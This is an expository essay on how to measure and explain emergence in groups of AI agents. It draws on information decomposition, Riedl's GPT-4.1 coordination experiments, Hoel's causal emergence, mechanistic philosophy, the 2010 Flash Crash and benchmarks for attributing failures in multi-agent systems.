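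Auber then removed the limit and added an agent that only observed. The observer estimated how "unexpected" the canvas was, meaning how much harder it was to produce than to describe, and the drawing agents tried to raise this score. They began to complete one another's shapes. One agent's eye became part of a face, and an oval beside a cat-like shape became a cat drinking milk. That scene has thousands of pixels, but three words describe it to a reader who already knows what cats and milk are. This is a good reason to measure descriptions relative to what the observer knows, as conditional Kolmogorov complexity does. The agents often misapplied this measure and drew plain circles and lines, as if only visually simple things were easy to describe.

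In the last phase, agents also had to predict how the canvas would change, and everyone could see a ranking of the best predictors. Other agents began to follow the leaders, until a new motif appeared elsewhere and the ranking changed. Auber interprets this as a hierarchy that belongs to the interaction and not to any agent. However, a public ranking itself encourages agents to follow whoever is at the top. He replies that some agents were imitated more than others even in the second phase, before any ranking existed, but he did not control for their position on the canvas or their order in the prompt. The sessions lasted about an hour, and the same model both drew and judged. Auber suggests repeating the experiment with hidden scores and a judge from a different family of models.

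## Measuring information that only the whole carries

When Auber's agents imitated a neighbour, an observer could learn the shared form from any one square of the canvas. When they completed one another's shapes, she had to look at several squares together to see a cat drinking milk. Both groups were coordinated, but they distributed information differently across the squares. Partial information decomposition is a set of methods for measuring this difference, and some researchers now use it to test whether a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals.

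### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information that two sources give about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, illustrate this with a person's two eyes. Either eye shows the colour of an object, so that information is redundant, but judging depth from the difference between two views takes both eyes, so that information is synergistic.

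For sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the decomposition is

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing gives about another. Each source alone gives its unique part and the redundant part:

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁ and I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

An analyst can estimate all three mutual informations from data, but they give only three equations for four unknowns. She needs an extra rule to determine one of the unknowns, usually the redundancy, and different rules give different answers.

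One of Williams and Beer's examples has three equally likely outcomes. Suppose a book's price will rise, fall or stay the same tomorrow. One agent knows only whether it will rise, and another knows only whether it will fall. Each has 0.918 bits of information, and together they have all 1.585 bits needed to know the outcome. For each outcome, Williams and Beer's rule takes the smaller of the two agents' amounts of information about it, then averages over the outcomes. A simpler rule, called minimum mutual information, takes the smaller of the two agents' totals.

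| Rule for redundancy | Redundant | Unique to each agent | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |

The simpler rule assigns no unique information to either agent, although they have different information, and it doubles the synergy. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, argue that Williams and Beer's rule does not fully capture redundancy either. Researchers still have not agreed on a rule. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that some of the properties researchers want from such a rule contradict one another. They add that the number of terms grows so fast with the number of sources that computing the full decomposition is infeasible for six or more.

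### The practical criterion

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses the decomposition to define causal emergence. A macro-variable is causally emergent if it gives information about the system's future that no single part gives. Because the macro-variable is a function of the parts, all the parts together always predict the future at least as well as it does. It can still be causally emergent because the definition compares it with the parts one at a time. Stricter versions compare it with every pair of parts, every group of three, and so on.

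Since the full decomposition is so hard to compute, Rosas and colleagues also offer a practical criterion. It takes the information that the present macro-state V gives about the next one, and subtracts what each part gives about that next macro-state:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

If Ψ is positive, the macro-variable is causally emergent under any redundancy rule that meets a few basic conditions.

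Suppose that two agents each post a 0 or a 1 every day. Before the first day, a fair coin decides whether their bits will always match or always differ. Within that limit, the bits are random. Whether they match is called their parity, and today's parity gives tomorrow's with certainty, which is 1 bit of information. Neither agent's bit today gives any information about tomorrow's parity. The score is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. (The analyst needs records of many such pairs, because the parity of any one pair never varies, and a constant carries no information.)

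Rosas and colleagues give a similar example and call it "causal decoupling", because the parity predicts its own future without predicting any single bit. If the parity instead determined one agent's next bit, they would call it "downward causation". This is a modest use of the term, because one line of code that compares two bits could produce the effect, and that line would be a sufficient micro-level cause of the kind Kim's exclusion argument relies on.

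Now suppose that a fair coin sets one bit at the start, and *n* agents all copy it and never change it. The macro-variable is the shared bit. Its current value gives 1 bit of information about its next value, but so does each agent's copy, and the formula subtracts the information from every copy. The score is 1 − *n*, or −9 for ten agents, although the group is perfectly coordinated. Rosas and colleagues point out that the criterion can subtract the same redundant information up to *n* times, so they treat a negative score as inconclusive.

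There was no synergy to miss in this case. There is also none in a naming-game population that has settled on a letter, since an observer can learn the letter from any one agent. Conventions are a standard example of emergence, yet by this measure a settled convention carries only redundant information. Any synergy would have to appear earlier, while the winning letter still depended on several agents' records.

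The criterion also gives mixed results for flocks. In a simulation of ten birds, Rosas and colleagues took the flock's centre as the macro-variable and varied how strongly the birds avoided one another. With no avoidance, the birds circled a slowly moving centre, and the flock failed the test because each bird's position revealed so much about where the centre would go. With strong avoidance, the birds scattered and the centre became unpredictable. The flock passed only at intermediate levels of avoidance. The researchers also simulated collisions between pairs of patterns, such as gliders, in the Game of Life on 15-by-15 grids. The types of pattern on the board scored 0.58 bits, which also met the criterion.

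A positive score does not require the parts to interact. Suppose two agents each toss their own coin on the first day and post that result every day, without reading the other's. The parity of the two bits is constant, and neither bit alone reveals it, so the score is again 1 bit. Riedl and Rosas warn about such cases in their reporting guidelines, writing that if the sum being subtracted is close to zero, a positive score reflects the macro-variable and not synergy.

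A control can separate the two pairs: the analyst shifts one agent's record by a few days and recalculates the score. The unconnected agents still score 1, because their bits never change. The connected agents' score drops to 0, because their bits reliably matched or differed only when compared on the same day. A study of real agents therefore needs such controls as well as a positive score.

### Ten agents and a hidden sum

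In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested groups of ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not send messages, see one another's guesses or learn the size of the group. After each round, they all received the same feedback, either "too high" or "too low".

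Agents that all behave the same way will usually fail. If the target is 137 and all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, too low. If they all move to 14, the total is 140, too high, and they can go back and forth forever. They would succeed if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13, but they have no way to arrange who guesses which number. Human groups can solve this puzzle reliably by settling into different roles.

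Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The "theory of mind" prompt kept the personas and told agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

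Riedl defined each agent's state as the difference between its guess and an equal share of the target, and the macro-variable as the group's total error. He sorted these values into two categories, low and high, because each game had few rounds and small samples inflate estimates of information.

He then compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same data. One kind of shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which broke the link between an agent and its habits. Others rearranged the guesses in time. He also removed steady trends, since agents that merely learn at different speeds can appear to complement one another. As a further check, he subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that only guessed the midpoint.

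On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. But when Riedl pooled the p-values of all 600 groups, the combined result was highly significant, and the corrected scores tended to be above zero with all three prompts. The evidence was weakest for the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.02). The evidence for synergy is therefore a small tendency across hundreds of groups, and the test could not reliably identify any single group as emergent.

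Riedl also measured synergy directly, between pairs of agents. It was significant in 37 per cent of groups with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the theory-of-mind prompt. This ranking changed with the method. With three categories instead of two, and with trends removed, only the plain and persona groups showed synergy. When Riedl compared the same three-category data with the simulated midpoint guessers, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy. He considers the second comparison stricter. Even so, it is hard to conclude which prompt produces the most synergy.

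The results on stability are clearer. Riedl calculated how much information the guesses of three agents together gave about the group's next error. The amount was indistinguishable from zero with the plain and persona prompts, but well above zero with the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). However, the third agent's guesses added almost no information beyond that from the best pair. Riedl concludes that these groups were stable because pairs of agents aligned with the overall feedback, which made their information largely redundant.

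Some agents also came to guess consistently higher than others. These differences appeared in more groups with personas than without, and in still more with the theory-of-mind prompt. Which personas a group contained made no detectable difference.

Success did not differ significantly between the three prompts, and neither synergy nor redundancy predicted it on its own. Groups did better when both were high (p = 0.014), which makes sense for a task that requires a shared aim and different contributions. This relationship is hard to measure because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop synergy. Riedl therefore used only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the groups that had already finished. He also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt helped groups succeed by increasing their synergy, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

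Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model and prompt. Groups using the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, solved the puzzle at most 14 per cent of the time. Groups using the other three solved it in 51 to 75 per cent of games. Agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, often got stuck. When an agent learned that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, it might keep rereading its instructions because it did not account for changes in the other agents' guesses. Riedl made these groups more reliable by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they noticed themselves reconsidering more than once.

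Riedl used a single task, which he chose because it rewards complementary behaviour, and did not test whether groups outperform a single agent. He cautions that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought, since it also occurs in very simple systems.

### A common standard for claims about AI

Riedl and Rosas want AI researchers to base all claims of emergence on measures like these. They complain that researchers use "synergy" for interactions inside a neural network, the gains from combining several agents, and the improvement when a person works with an AI system. Without a shared criterion, researchers cannot compare such claims or properly dispute them. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They argue that this criterion does not depend on how researchers score performance,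 unlike the "emergent abilities" identified by jumps in benchmark scores.

Riedl and Rosas apply the idea to a study of people answering questions with an AI assistant. People did better with the AI's help even on questions it could not answer alone. Riedl and Rosas conclude that the improvement came from neither partner separately and was therefore synergy. They count it as synergy even if the AI only prompted people to use something they already knew. This follows from the definition, but it means a hint that jogs someone's memory is enough for emergence.

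Mediano and colleagues admit that the theory leaves four choices to the researcher. The most basic is what counts as a part. In a language model, it could be a neuron, a layer or something in between. They show how much this choice matters with two random bits and a target that depends on whether the bits match. If the parts are the two bits, all the information about the target is synergistic. But an analyst could instead treat whether the bits match as one part and the value of the first bit as the other. All the information is then unique to one part, and none is synergistic. They regard this as a strength, because the results of a theory about wholes and parts should change when the parts change. That seems fair for separate programs, which have fairly natural boundaries, but less helpful for agents that share a memory.

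Researchers must also choose the target, the timescale and the redundancy rule. For the pair of agents with constant parity, the score is 1 bit if the macro-variable is the parity and 0 if it is the first agent's bit. If the agents tossed a new coin every Monday, today's parity would usually predict tomorrow's but not next week's. The choice of redundancy rule can change the amount of synergy by a factor of two, as in the book-price example. Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to justify each choice in advance and to check whether the result holds under reasonable alternatives.

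They also present their criterion as falsifiable, but this is only partly true in practice. A negative score on the practical criterion is inconclusive, nobody can compute the full decomposition for ten agents, and testing pairs misses any synergy that requires three or more agents. For groups of realistic size, these tests can support a claim of emergence much more easily than they can refute one.

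### Hoel's comparison of scales

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi had proposed another measure of causal emergence in 2013. It compares the effective information of a detailed description of the whole system with that of a coarse-grained one, rather than comparing the whole with its separate parts. To calculate effective information, the analyst puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and works out how much she can infer about the chosen state from the next one.

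Suppose two shops, A and B, each charge either 10 or a discounted price of 8, which gives four possible states. If neither shop discounts today, neither will tomorrow. If at least one does, then only A, only B, or both will discount tomorrow, with equal probability. If an analyst sets each state equally often, all four are equally common the next day, so the next state has 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which state she set leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty in three cases and none in the fourth, or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

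The analyst then merges the three states with a discount, leaving two states, "discount" and "no discount". Each always leads to itself. If she sets both equally often, she can tell from the next state which one she set, so the effective information is 1 bit. On Hoel's account, the coarse description therefore has more causal power than the detailed one. This would be true even without randomness. If any discount always led to both shops charging 8 the next day, the effective information would again be 0.81 bits for the detailed description and 1 bit for the coarse one.

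As Rosas and colleagues explain, coarse-graining can never increase ordinary mutual information. Effective information can rise because the analyst changes how often she sets each state. In the detailed test, three quarters of her settings include a discount, but in the coarse test only half do. If she reruns the detailed test with "no discount" half the time and each of the other states a sixth of the time, it also gives exactly 1 bit, so the whole gain in this example comes from changing how often she sets each state.

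Rosas and colleagues object that the measure may count transitions that never happen. A market that starts without discounts will never have one under this rule, yet the test gives the discount states most of the weight. They add that analysts rarely know all of a system's micro-level transition probabilities, although this is less of a problem for software, where an engineer can often set the state and run the code.

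Philosophers have raised related objections. Joe Dewhurst argued in 2021 that effective information supports only epistemic causal emergence, in which describing an intervention at the macro level is more informative for us. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee argued in 2022 that the equal weighting comes from the analyst, not the system, and that macro-level interventions can be ambiguous. Suppose a discount by both shops always ended the next day, while a discount by one shop always led to another discount. The effect of setting the market to "discount" would then depend on whether the analyst made one shop discount or both. Hoel's method would average the three cases and give a one-in-three chance that discounts end, although the chance in each case is either zero or one.

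Hoel has given a partial answer. He and Renzo Comolatti found that coarse-graining can also raise many other measures of causation, so the result isn't unique to effective information. In a 2025 revision, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, he divided a system's causal workings among its scales according to what each adds, instead of looking for a single best scale. He therefore doesn't have to claim that the macro level is best, but Dewhurst's worry remains, because the detailed rule for the two shops already implies everything in the coarse one.

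### What a positive score shows

A positive score on the practical criterion is also compatible with reduction. Anyone who knows the rule for the two agents with constant parity, and how the coin landed, can deduce their parity on any future day without running the system. The pair is therefore not even weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory concerns predictive power and not whether anyone can explain the whole from its parts, so it does not bear on strong emergence as Chalmers defines it. The scores of Riedl's groups are compatible with reduction too, because the full micro-description determines the groups' guesses whatever the scores are.

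If a score remains after suitable controls, it shows that the parts fit together in a way that examining them one at a time would miss. This helps an investigator who has only logs and wants to know whether agents are coordinating. Mediano and colleagues explain that measurements of a system nobody has interfered with generally support claims about prediction, while controlled interventions can support claims about causes. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so he can say that a prompt changed how a group behaved, but he calculated the synergy scores from observations of the agents' guesses.

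The scores also don't show how the parts coordinate. The two agents with constant parity might send each other a message every morning, read from the same list of random bits, or run copies of one random-number generator with the same starting value. All three arrangements would give a score of 1 bit, which would drop to 0 when the analyst shifted one record in time. She would have to read the code or cut the connection between the agents to find out which arrangement they used.

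## Explaining a collective by its mechanism

An investigator who reads the agents' code or cuts the connection between them is looking for a mechanism. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a set-up and a finish. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. In one of the paper's examples, a nerve cell releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and change its voltage. A diagram of the form A → B → C explains this process only if we can say which activity each arrow stands for.

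The philosopher Wesley Salmon called explanations of this kind constitutive, because they explain an event by its parts and their organisation. Etiological explanations cite its earlier causes. The book price climbed, etiologically, because one shopkeeper wanted to undercut his rival and the other wanted a premium. The constitutive explanation is that two programs, connected in a ring, multiply each other's prices by a combined factor of more than 1 each round.

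In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists find mechanisms. They start with a phenomenon, divide it into simpler tasks (decomposition) and work out which part performs each task (localisation). They must then show that the parts, organised as they are, produce the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* compares these methods to reverse engineering. Machamer and colleagues developed their account for neurobiology and molecular biology, and left open whether it also covers social mechanisms.

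A small team of AI agents seems to suit the recipe well. A reader agent copies the amount from each invoice, a checker compares it with the purchase order and corrects mistakes, and a payer sends the money. The phenomenon to be explained is that suppliers receive the right amount. Each task belongs to one agent, and the sequence of tasks explains why a misread invoice does not lead to a wrong payment.

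### Near-decomposability

Decomposition works best in systems that Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he gave the example of a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take days to even out. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other rooms only through their average temperatures.

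Prices can behave the same way. Suppose a city has two shops in the north, charging 8 and 12, and two in the south, charging 18 and 22. Each day, every shop sets its new price at 59 per cent of its own old price, plus 39 per cent of its neighbour's and 1 per cent of each distant shop's. The gap between neighbours shrinks by 80 per cent a day, from 4 to about 0.03 after three days. The gap between the northern and southern averages shrinks by only 4 per cent a day and takes 17 days to halve. After the first few days, an analyst can treat each pair as a single shop.

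If the weights are 35, 25, 20 and 20 per cent instead, the gap between neighbours shrinks by 90 per cent a day and the gap between the pairs by 80 per cent, so the pairs never behave as separate units. Agents that all read one message board are more like this second city, because a message from any of them can reach all the others at once.

Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition as a useful first assumption that may turn out to be wrong. Wimsatt adds that an evolved system may need several complementary decompositions. One could divide a group of agents by who owns them and also by which files they share, but neither division would necessarily explain everything the group does.

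### Craver's test for parts

Not everything inside a system belongs to the mechanism for a given phenomenon. In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability for deciding what does. If changing a part's activity can change what the whole does, and vice versa, that is enough to show that the activity is relevant. Showing that it is irrelevant requires only that neither change is possible.

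*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) illustrates the test with the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The folding begins when certain cells release potassium. A biologist can work upwards by blocking the potassium channels, which affects the folding, or downwards by touching the plant, which affects the cells.

An engineer can switch off the invoice team's checker and see whether wrong payments increase. She can also send in a misread invoice and see whether the checker responds. Switching off a fourth agent that only writes a daily summary would leave the payments unchanged, although new invoices would change what it writes. Craver excluded blood flow from the mechanisms of thought on similar grounds. Blood flow increases during mental tasks, but people could still perform the tasks without the increase.

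Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that the downward half of the test is impossible. Craver adopted Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention, under which a change to X may affect Y only through X. Suppose the engineer intervenes on the team's accuracy to test its effect on the checker. Accuracy supervenes on what the agents do, so whatever changes it must also change at least one agent. But accuracy is not a separate cause of what the agents do, so the intervention changes the accuracy and the agent along two different paths, which philosophers call a "fat-handed" intervention. Such an intervention is not ideal, so Craver's test, taken literally, implies that nothing is ever a part of a mechanism.

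Woodward, as described earlier, later allowed an intervention on a variable to also change the things that variable consists of. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that a whole and its parts then pass his test for causing each other, although most mechanists think that constitution is not causation. The pair block this result by requiring that a cause can change strictly before its effect does. Even then, the experiments might show only that the same interventions happen to change both the whole and the part. So they add the criterion that every known way of changing the whole also changes some part. If researchers keep looking and never find an exception, constitution is the best explanation. This is easier to establish in software. An engineer who defines accuracy in terms of the payments already knows that she cannot change one without the other, though she still has to find out which agents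 matter.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer by changing what counts as intervening on the whole. They treat a phenomenon as a process with an input and an output, such as touching a worm's head and the worm moving backwards. An experimenter then only has to change the input, which is an ordinary cause. A component is relevant if it lies causally between the input and the output. They consider four findings sufficient to establish this, which for the checker would be:

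- Inhibition: when invoices arrive and the engineer blocks the checker, the payments change.
- Stimulation: when she triggers the checker's correction herself, the right payment follows.
- Observation: when an invoice arrives and the right payment follows, the checker has been active in between.
- Matching: the activity she blocked or triggered is of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity she observed.

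Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that changing the input doesn't change the phenomenon. Changing how the worm responds to touch would require rewiring its nervous system. They argue that the new account makes constitutive explanation just a kind of causal explanation. They also point out that the account gives no grounds for excluding any part, because a part that fails the conditions may still be relevant. The first objection matters little to an engineer who wants to repair the team. The second matters more to someone investigating an incident, who often needs to show that most of the agents had nothing to do with it.

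### Agents that leave, back each other up or change

Craver and colleagues accept that their conditions miss some components. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one normally makes no difference. Suppose the invoice team has two checkers, each of which catches every mistake, and the reader misreads 10 invoices in 100. Removing one checker causes no wrong payments, but removing both causes 10.

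An engineer could look for such backups by removing agents in groups, but 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three. Reading the agents' instructions may reveal a planned backup, but is less likely to reveal that one agent would take over the work of another that was removed.

Some components are also relevant without doing anything. A bicycle needs the bracket that holds its pedal axle, but nobody can move the bicycle by stimulating the bracket. Similarly, if an engineer deletes a shared message board, the agents can no longer coordinate, but the board has no activity she could trigger to make them coordinate.

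Changing membership is less of a problem if the explanation refers to roles. Machamer and colleagues define a function as the role that an entity's activity plays in a mechanism, so the explanation of the invoice team still holds if a new agent replaces the checker and does the same job. It fails if the agents reorganise the work whenever an agent leaves. The OpenAI agents did some of both, taking over projects from agents whose runs had ended and delegating tasks to one another.

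The boundaries of the system may also be unclear. Craver and colleagues do not require sharp ones. They say the erosion of a riverbank has a mechanism, although no definite object does the eroding. Wimsatt recommends drawing the boundary widely enough to include every relevant part. For a team of agents, the relevant parts might include its users, the websites it reads and other customers' traffic on the same server. Which of these are relevant depends on the phenomenon being explained. Server traffic, for example, may affect the exact wording of a message but not whether the team pays the right amount.

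The matching condition is harder to meet when components change by interacting. Suppose a pricing program has learned to punish discounts. An engineer who replaced it with a program trained against a fixed rival would be testing a different activity from the one she had observed. To test the same activity, she has to copy the original program with its table or record intact.

### The Flash Crash

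On 6 May 2010, American share prices were falling amid worries about European government debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. in New York they plunged, and within minutes the Dow Jones Industrial Average was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below its previous close. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, reached its low at 2:45:28, when an automatic safeguard stopped trading in it for five seconds. Most prices then recovered to near their earlier levels by about 3 p.m. Before they did, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

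The staff of two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published an explanation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's sales target was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and hold positions briefly, bought some of the contracts and then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

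This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its target was 900. If traders passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 20,000, its target rose to 1,800, although there were no new buyers. Other programs bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which pushed down share prices too.

This is a mechanistic explanation with parts, activities and a feedback loop. CME, which runs the E-mini market, disputed the role the explanation gave to the selling program. The program's contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and CME said the program sold more than half of them while prices were recovering. The regulators' figures are consistent with that timing, because the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when prices reached their low.

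*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017) used records that linked every E-mini transaction to an account. It classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. An earlier draft had concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Both findings can be true because a trading rule that works well on a calm day can make a large sale more disruptive. If that happened in the crash, testing each program under ordinary conditions would not have revealed the danger.

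In April 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he did not intend to fulfil, a practice known as spoofing. The program moved the orders with the market to keep them from being filled, and they gave other traders the impression that many people wanted to sell. On the day of the crash, they were worth up to about $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of the sell orders in the E-mini's order book. He switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., roughly five minutes before the low. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how far prices would have fallen without him.

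Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin tried to answer that question in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017). They used detailed records of orders and trades to estimate how prices usually moved after orders like Sarao's. The effects were real but extremely small, so they thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. They favoured the regulators' explanation, that a large sale had entered an already fragile market.

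This is decent evidence against blaming Sarao alone, but it relies on a statistical estimate of what would have happened without him. The records contained his orders, but not how everyone else would have traded if he had stayed out of the market. As with the replayed log of book prices, deleting his orders and leaving the other traders' orders unchanged would not answer that question. An exact answer would have required rerunning all the firms' programs, with the same people supervising them, from the same starting point. Some of the disagreement is also about what to explain. The selling program may explain why prices fell that afternoon, the high-frequency traders why they fell so fast, and the absence of buyers why some shares traded for a cent.

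### Finding the agent to blame

The cause of a failure in a team of language-model agents can be hard to find from its logs, though engineers can often rerun the team, which should help. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. When language models read the logs, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

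*AgenTracer* (2026) reports that advanced reasoning models generally scored below 10 per cent. Its own small model, trained to trace failures, outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18 per cent. Those are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, cites about ten other methods and benchmarks, including one that turns logs into causal graphs.

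Researchers need a definition of the right answer before they can measure accuracy. *ReCast* (2026) gives one based on intervention. The method keeps everything before step *t* the same, replaces the agent's action at *t* with a correct one, and runs the system again from there. If the task now succeeds, step *t* was a decisive error, and the earliest such error is the root cause.

More than one step can meet this condition, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges. Suppose the reader enters $1,250 for an invoice of $12.50, the checker approves it and the payer sends the money. Correcting any of the three actions would prevent the wrong payment. The rule selects the reader because it acted first, but a manager who installed the checker to catch this mistake might reasonably blame the checker.

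A failure may also have no step that meets the condition. If two readers each enter one half of an invoice and both make a mistake, correcting only one mistake still leaves the total wrong. Neither mistake is decisive, even though the two together make up the whole failure.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for chance and interactions between steps. It replays a step many times under the same random policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It then divides responsibility among steps using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds across every order in which they could join. So far, its creator has validated it on synthetic cases with known answers.

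Shapley values divide responsibility sensibly, but they can hide how the parts are organised. If either of two checkers can prevent all 10 wrong payments alone, whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 5 over the two joining orders. If the two can prevent the wrong payments only by working together, whichever joins second adds 10, so each again averages 5. Removing one checker has no effect in the first team but lets through 10 wrong payments in the second, even though the Shapley values are the same.

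*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids disputes about what caused a failure by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then introducing an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. The labels are much more reliable as a result, but every failure is, by design, the fault of some agent. A tool could do well on these runs and still wrongly blame an agent when the fault lies in how the team is set up.

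Such faults seem to be common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST, Cemri and colleagues' classification of failures, identifies 14 types in more than 1,600 runs and shows that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. If no agent was told whether amounts were in dollars or cents, the most useful diagnosis may be that the instructions were incomplete.

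### Explaining by the shape of a network

Some philosophers think certain systems need a different kind of explanation. In *Topological explanations and robustness in biological sciences* (2010), Philippe Huneman argued that a system's behaviour can follow from the shape of its network, whatever activities go on in it. For instance, an ecological community may survive the random loss of many species because most species have few links to the others.

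Much can follow from the shape of a group's connections alone. Suppose that in one group of 100 agents, one agent is a coordinator and the others exchange messages only with it. In another, the 100 agents form a ring and each exchanges messages with its two neighbours. If two randomly chosen agents fail, the first group stays connected 98 per cent of the time, because the coordinator is one of the two in only 2 per cent of cases. The ring stays connected only if the two are neighbours, so it splits 98 per cent of the time. These figures are the same whether the agents pay invoices or write software. They also explain why removing one agent so often changes nothing, which Craver's test handled poorly.

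Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argued more broadly, in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* (2013), that some explanations of the brain describe the whole network, or give equations for how it changes over time, without assigning tasks to separate parts. Because they regarded decomposition and localisation as the core of mechanistic explanation, they concluded that these explanations are not mechanistic. A market in which every program responds to every other might be a similar case.

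Bechtel replies that mechanisms can be dynamic. In *Dynamic mechanistic explanation* (2010), he and Adele Abrahamsen discuss the daily clock in living cells. In fruit flies, a gene produces a protein that builds up and eventually shuts the gene off. When the protein has broken down, the gene starts again. Biologists found these parts by ordinary decomposition, but they could not tell from the steps alone whether the cycle would continue or die out. They needed equations to show that it could continue. Bechtel and Abrahamsen therefore think that scientists should take a system apart and then use a model to put it back together. The regulators' account of the Flash Crash could be developed this way, by simulating its feedback loop to test whether it produces a crash of the right size.

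In *The Explanatory Power of Network Models* (2016), Craver accepts that the shape of a network can matter, but argues that a network model explains something only if its points and lines represent the relevant parts and interactions. Mathematics alone does not show which fact explains the other. The layout of the seven bridges in eighteenth-century Königsberg explains why nobody could cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. Someone who learned that such a walk was impossible could infer something about the layout, but the impossibility would not explain where the bridges were.

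Craver's point seems right for groups of agents, because an analyst can draw several networks for the same group. A line between two agents could mean that one can send messages to the other, that it has done so, or that their outputs are correlated. The 98 per cent figures hold only if the lines are the routes that messages must take. Two agents that read from the same list of random bits would be linked in the network of correlations, but there would be no connection between them to cut.

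## Minimal models and universality

Craver requires the points and lines of a network model to represent real parts and interactions. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that some models explain without resembling their targets in this way. The parts of such a "minimal model" may look nothing like those of the real system, provided someone can show that the differences do not matter. This would be convenient for studying groups of AI agents, because an analyst could use a few equations to explain what thousands of them do, without modeling any agent in detail.

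### A caricature of a fluid

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations, which contain nothing about molecules, to predict how water, oil and air flow. Batterman and Rice's main example is a much cruder model of the same flows, the lattice gas automaton. Its particles move on a hexagonal grid, one step at a time, each in one of six directions. When particles collide and their momenta cancel out, as in a head-on collision, they all turn by 60 degrees. Real molecules don't behave this way, but with thousands of particles and some averaging, the model reproduces real flow patterns, including how fluid moves fastest along the middle of a pipe.

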